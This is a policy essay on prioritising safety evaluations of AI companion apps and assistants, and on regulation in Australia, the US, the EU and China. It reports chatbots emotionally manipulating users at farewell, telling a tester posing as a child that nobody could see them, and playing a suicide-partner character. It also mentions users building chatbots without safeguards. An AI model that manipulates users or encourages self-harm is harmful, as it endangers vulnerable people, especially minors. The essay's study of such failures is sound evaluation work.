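The companion app does the least harm of the three but deserves the next test. Hardly anyone has examined it, so a tester is likely to find something new, and its maker is fairly willing to act on the findings. Misbehavior is easiest to find in the uncensored model, but testing it achieves almost nothing unless someone other than its maker, such as the website that hosts it, is prepared to act.

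The ranking is sensitive to its assumptions. The assistant should come first if the chance that the app's maker would act were below 36%, or if a test of the app cost twice as much. In the second case, spending the price of one assistant test on the app would avert only 1.35 harms. Each test of the app can also change the value of the next. If the first halves the chance of finding another new fault, a second would avert 1.35 harms, and the evaluator should test the assistant instead. An evaluator who applies the formula before each test therefore ends up testing a mixture of systems.

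The same formula applies to a frontier test for dangerous abilities. Suppose the test has the assistant's percentages (10%, 20% and 90%) and the catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 harms. If the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.023%, the test averts about 4 expected harms, more than testing any of the three products. At 0.005% it averts 0.9, less than testing either the companion app or the assistant. At 1% it averts 180, far more than testing any of the products. People who disagree about whether to test frontier models or companion apps often agree about the apps but assume different numbers for the catastrophe, frequently without stating them.

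Some tests are worth doing even though they don't directly prevent harm. The random sample of small apps will mostly turn up dull products with few users, but it is the only part of the work that can correct the guesses in the table for apps nobody has complained about.

### A mixed portfolio

The split below is a value judgement. No formula can produce the right division for the whole field, because two main inputs, the chance of catastrophe and the harm rates of small apps, are unknown. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) also points out that choosing what to test always involves a value judgement, because evaluators can't assess every use.

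| Part of the portfolio | Share of effort | Choice of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | 35% | Every leading model, closed or open-weight, with and without safeguards |
| The most-used products | 30% | Every product above a set share of use, tested as a finished product in long conversations |
| Medium-sized products and popular base models | 15% | Picked with probability proportional to use |
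| Small products | 10% | Picked at random, including services that exist only on the web |
| New reports of harm | 10% | Picked by the harm that a test is likely to avert |

Tests for dangerous abilities get the largest share because published forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point, and the losses would be immense if the worse forecasts are right. They don't get more because laboratories already run many of these tests, and further tests of the same model are worth less. The 10% for small products is based on the random tenth in the tax simulation. Holding money back for new reports lets evaluators respond within weeks when, for example, complaints surge after a product update.

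Several findings should change these proportions. A new laboratory trial in which current models helped novices a lot would justify moving money towards testing for dangerous abilities, and a series of trials with no effect would justify moving some away. If small apps in the random draw failed about as often as large ones, evaluators could shrink the draw and rely on the larger apps. If small apps failed five times as often, evaluators should first find out how many people use them before spending more. And if apps built on the same base model failed at similar rates, some of the money for small products could go to testing base models instead.

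The split is for the field as a whole, and each evaluator's own budget should depend on which tests the others have left undone. Since laboratories and government institutes already concentrate on frontier models, a new evaluator with a modest budget could reasonably spend all of it on companion products, including a random sample of the small ones, until the field's total effort looked more balanced.

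## Who can test small apps, and what the law requires

An evaluator who picks twenty small apps at random still has to get access to them, and then find someone willing to fix the problems the tests find. Both are harder with a one-person website than with OpenAI. Determined outsiders can overcome most of the obstacles to testing, but only a government can make a company answer questions.

### Obstacles for outside testers

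Many services' terms ban automated access, attempts to bypass filters, and lying about age. A useful test may involve all three. A company that notices can close the tester's account halfway through a long conversation. Companies could remove much of this risk by promising not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find, as many software companies already promise security researchers.

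Small apps usually put part of the product behind a paywall. Seewa AI, one of the companion sites in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), allows ten free messages a day. To send 100, a tester would need ten days or a subscription, which starts at $12.49 a month. HereHaven, a rival, gives paying users longer replies and more personas, so a test of the free version doesn't cover the product that subscribers use. Paying people to talk to the apps would cost far more than the subscriptions. At Seewa's price, a month's access to all 489 companion apps in the app-store survey would cost about $6,100.

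Companies can also change models without telling anyone. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned four companion services and found that each used several models (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). The published percentages are consistent with nine models at Chai and six at Nomi, including some that don't write chat replies. A tester can't normally tell which model wrote an answer. Testing may also change the product. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all used customers' conversations for fine-tuning, so a company could unknowingly train its next model on an evaluator's questions.

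Posing as a child in distress raises harder questions, because real people may read the messages and the tester may break the law. The deception itself is easy to defend in principle, since no real child takes part and a company that knew about the test might behave differently. But Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania, told the Bureau that he and his wife read flagged content themselves, so they could lose sleep over an invented suicidal teenager or overlook a real one. Australia's definition of child sexual exploitation material includes text and material made with AI, so a tester who plays a 12-year-old and draws out a sexual reply might help create something illegal.

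A careful tester would get legal advice and ethical approval first, stop at the first clear failure, and tell the company soon after. The results can matter. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that a public filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy quotes a character assuring an adult researcher who was posing as a 12-year-old that nobody could see them.

### OpenCharacter

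Minh Luong, a developer in London, built the character platform OpenCharacter alone. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Many of those users came from Character.AI communities. By his account, OpenCharacter now has 100,000 users. The average user spent about half an hour a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

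Luong let OpenCharacter's users connect their own AI models, including uncensored ones that would "pretty much say anything". The same character may give cautious replies on one model and reckless ones on another, so there is no single version of OpenCharacter to test. An evaluator would need the operator's records to know which models people use most.

Luong could read users' conversations and found many of them disturbing. He said most were romantic or sexual role-play and the users seemed to be "on the younger side". But OpenCharacter didn't collect users' ages, so nobody can say how many were children.

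OpenCharacter is among the products that best fit the claim about open-weight persona apps. The account comes from one developer's recollection, and the Bureau does not report that the app injured anyone. Still, the case shows that a product can have a substantial audience without a safety team or a known base model.

An evaluator who found a fault would also struggle to get it fixed. The site's operator cannot repair a model that a user has supplied, but could refuse to connect certain models or filter what passes through the site. Luong no longer makes those decisions because he has sold OpenCharacter to an undisclosed buyer.

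Other small developers are easier to reach. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and had nearly 400 users when he spoke to the Bureau. According to the site, their conversations were encrypted, but Campo showed the reporter that he could read every one and said he needed to encrypt them as soon as possible. A developer like Campo has no safety staff but can change the whole product without asking anyone.

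Some developers may also be unwilling to add safeguards. Fancsiki thought stronger age checks would drive users away, and HereHaven's developer said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI. When a large platform tightens its rules, some of its users move to places with fewer rules, so an evaluator who looks only at the large platform will overestimate the improvement. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's bankruptcy announcement, says the platform will close if no suitable buyer comes forward. Its closure could send far more people to smaller competitors.

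### What Australia made four companies disclose

The eSafety Commissioner can require a company to explain how it protects users. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, a character platform that offers sexual content. The questions covered July to September of that year.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile testing by the company | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
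| Checks on users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half of models | None |
| Checks on the chatbot's replies for self-harm | All relevant models | Relevant models that it hosts itself | Conflicting figures | None |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |

All four companies said they tested their models by trying to make them misbehave. Chub AI reported making no changes as a result during those three months. It relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, and had no system for checking the replies. Nomi had seven employees and said they spent some time on safety, but none had a dedicated safety job.

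These are the companies' own answers. eSafety did not test the products, and some of its findings are hard to reconcile. It concluded that Chai did not direct people to help when they mentioned self-harm, but Chai said a special model took over such conversations and offered "resources and de-escalation". According to one passage, Nomi checked replies for self-harm on all but 17% of its models, but according to another, it did so on only 17%.

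Filtering every model also does not guarantee safety. Common Sense Media's testers had got sexual and dangerous replies from Character.AI earlier that year. The regulator asked how often the companies' safety tools made mistakes, but received little usable information. Chub AI did not know, Nomi had stopped recording some of the figures, and Chai rated its error rates "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its methods did not produce such a number. An outside test of the finished app would help provide the missing information, and the companies' answers would help testers decide where to look.

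The answers also contain rare information about base models. Every model Chub AI used was "community fine-tuned", meaning that members of a site such as Hugging Face had modified and shared it. Chub AI had fine-tuned 56% of these models further. Community fine-tuned models made up 15% of Character.AI's models and 17% of Nomi's, while Chai reported none. These percentages count models, not conversations, so a model that handled nearly all of Nomi's chats would count the same as one that generated a few images.

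The complaint figures are almost useless for comparing the companies. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, while Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI's terms did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so a report about it could hardly count as a confirmed breach. A company's total can be low because it has few users, few staff to confirm reports, or no rule against the reported content.

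In a separate survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, the regulator found that 8% had ever used an AI companion, including 5% who had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI (about eight children) and 0.3% Nomi (about six). But among children who had used either a companion or an assistant, 54% had used one for purposes such as getting advice on a situation or talking about their feelings. Much of the companionship that concerns regulators therefore takes place on AI assistants.

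Official pressure did lead to changes. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and ended its chat service for those under 18. Chai stopped offering free access in the country, and Nomi said it had improved its detection of self-harm and child abuse material. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, after the regulator had begun engaging with companies but shortly before the formal notices. Before the block, a message on some restricted characters had advised Australians to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. The block probably won't stop people who saw that advice.

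### The American inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a similar exercise in September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). The FTC asked what the companies had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots when acting as companions and to limit harm to children.

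The commission has not yet published its findings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the news service MLex (2026) in June that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". He said that such studies usually take about five years, and that the commission had chosen only a few firms because it did not want its report to describe an industry that had since changed.

That is a sensible way to get a quick answer about the largest products. But Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, is the only one of the seven companies whose main business is companionship, and two of the others are Meta and its subsidiary. Ferguson hopes to give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes. The report could do that for ChatGPT and Instagram, but it won't show whether Replika, Chai or sites like OpenCharacter need different rules. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies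 over potential AI risks* covers a later, separate investigation.

### Laws based on computing power

Lawmakers have to define which systems a rule covers before anyone has measured their harm. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computation used to train a model, because developers can calculate it before release and it roughly tracks the model's ability.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models above 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common approximation shows where a given model falls:

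*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

Meta's characters started from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 63% of the European threshold and 6% of the Californian one. GPT-J, the model behind the Chai character in the Belgian case, had 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its training took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, one seven-hundredth of the European threshold.

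Fine-tuning hardly changes these totals. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 100 million tokens of romantic role-play would add one part in 150,000 to the model's total. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power, which is far more than any small companion app uses.

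The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, partly based on how many people use it. But the evaluation would still cover only the model and leave out the persona, memory and notifications. The AI Act also has rules for finished products, including a ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, chatbot providers have also had to disclose since 2 August 2026 that users are not talking to a human. This disclosure is useful, but the rule doesn't require anyone to test how the chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

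### Laws based on the product

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. The law sets no minimum size, so it covers a site with 400 users if Californians can use it. It probably covers ChatGPT too, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how it is advertised.

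Under SB 243, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must publish it. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to test whether the procedure works. The referral counts will be hard to interpret without usage figures, and a high count may just mean that the operator is good at detecting suicidal thoughts. The law also allows individuals to sue, and Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they can do so without waiting for a regulator.

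China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to requiring a test of every companion app. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that the rules cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Another firm, Han Kun (2026), lists virtual partners and AI counselling among the typical cases. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

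In China, a provider must assess its own service and send the authorities a report before launch, whatever the service's size. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when its technology changes significantly. A Chinese equivalent of OpenCharacter, which has 100,000 users, would have needed an assessment before launch, even though it would be far below the first threshold and would reach the second only if every user was active each month.

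The report has to cover emergency responses, training data, the number and ages of users, and how long they spend on the service. Researchers elsewhere lack this information about who uses a service and for how long. But providers give it to provincial officials, who review the reports on paper once a year, so someone would still have to check the claims against the product.

Outsiders could easily check some of the rules. For example, providers must let users leave promptly and must not obstruct them by prolonging the conversation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who examined 1,200 farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies. A regulator could repeat that test on any app in an afternoon.

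| Law | Small app on an open-weight model | Leading general assistant | Model run at home | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | No | Its model, usually | Only the original developer, if above the threshold | Required | Serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | No | Its model, if above the threshold | Only the original developer, if above the threshold | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it | Critical incidents and summaries of risk |
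| California SB 243 | Yes | Probably | No | Not required | Yearly crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| China's rules | Yes | If it offers continuing emotional interaction | No | Self-assessment | Assessment sent to officials |

The Chinese definition is least clear where assistants and companions overlap. A company that adds a virtual girlfriend to its assistant needs an assessment, but it is less clear whether it needs one when users grow attached to an ordinary assistant, as they did to GPT-4o. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for defining key concepts poorly and leaving it unclear which company is responsible. They want separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly, which would help where one firm writes the persona and another provides the model.

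Penalties vary widely by country. China's rules allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and officials can also suspend a service. Australia's online safety codes, which cover AI companions and require regular testing with documented results, allow penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that Britain's Online Safety Act may cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm or shows pornography to a child, but that manipulative or addictive design is not illegal.

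### Stores, hosts and payment companies

A regulator who can't find an app's maker may still be able to find the company that distributes the app, runs its model or processes its payments. China requires app stores to verify a companion app's safety assessment before listing it, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This approach could let regulators reach hundreds of small developers through a few large companies.

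Elsewhere, stores have done less. In 2025 the four services that answered the Australian notices relied on store age ratings, users' statements about their age, or both. But Apple's store applied its age check only when parents had turned on parental controls. In February 2026, Apple announced stricter checks for adult apps in Australia ahead of new codes. A rating also helps only if it is accurate. Public Citizen found that Google Play rated Lovey-Dovey suitable for teenagers, although the app's description promised "exciting romantic chats".

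App stores have no power over websites. An analysis cited by the Bureau and linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that British users make 46 million to 91 million visits a month to 110 AI companion sites.

Hosts that only store models can remove them, but usually too late. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that its maker had trained on an offensive message board, but copies stayed in circulation. The site has thousands of uncensored models, so removal suits a few exceptionally dangerous ones better than the whole category.

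Companies that run a model on an app's behalf have more control, because every message passes through their computers. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and provided the safety measures. The partner checked what users wrote but not what the model replied. Persuading the partner to check replies too could improve every app it serves, and testing its service would cost less than testing each app.

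Payment companies can get a business to change faster than most regulators can. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Payment pressure can also affect much more than its target. Two months later, the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search because payment companies objected to some of them. Neither measure affects free software on a home computer. Payment pressure makes most sense after a regulator or court has identified a specific offence, since a card company has little reason to investigate carefully before it cuts off a business.

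### Privacy, fiction and small firms

One objection to these laws is that protecting users often means collecting more information about them. An age check may require an identity document, and China's rules require providers to collect an emergency contact. One of the companies that would hold this data falsely promised encryption. Even a large company's promises may not last. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including Character.AI's app and users' chat histories, and that the deal depends on transferring those records without asking users again.

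The privacy objection is strongest against making every small app run its own age checks. A store or specialist service could instead confirm that someone is an adult without passing on their name or date of birth. Most safety testing needs no customer data, because testers can write the conversations themselves. Regulators can also ask for totals, such as hours of use by age group, instead of transcripts.

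Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification, content restrictions and bans, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls might work well on ChatGPT, but they are a weak safeguard for small companion apps because very few of these apps seem to have them, and parents cannot adjust settings on a site they have never heard of.

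Adults also have good reason to worry about their fiction. Chai told the Australian regulator that it deliberately avoids software that looks for negative emotion, because it considers this "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". That objection is reasonable, since such software would repeatedly flag a tragedy. Chai says it instead tries to identify what the user wants to do. Evaluators can similarly test whether a chatbot encourages the user's own suicide, and ignore murder and heartbreak in stories. Some cases will remain difficult, because people in trouble sometimes describe themselves through a character.

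Complying with chatbot safety laws is a burden for small firms. Nomi had seven employees, and Seewa AI earned about $100 a month. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and warns of a patchwork that would be hard to follow. MLex found that at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors. A student with a new app may ignore all these laws, whereas a large company can pay lawyers to compare them.

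Exempting small firms would be a poor solution because it would leave out the services where nobody is responsible for safety. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, argues that chatbots should meet product-safety rules before they go on sale, as toys and medicines do. A full medical-style trial would put Seewa out of business, but a developer who can build a companion site in three weeks can meet a few basic duties, such as adding a crisis message, removing a character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and telling the truth about encryption. Regulators could provide a free standard test, pay for random checks, and require a fuller assessment once an app reaches a set number of users.

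Some people will get around any of these rules. Cristina López G., a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that users are already teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards. Those users reach the model without going through an app store or a payment company, and only the company that trained the model could have made it safer.
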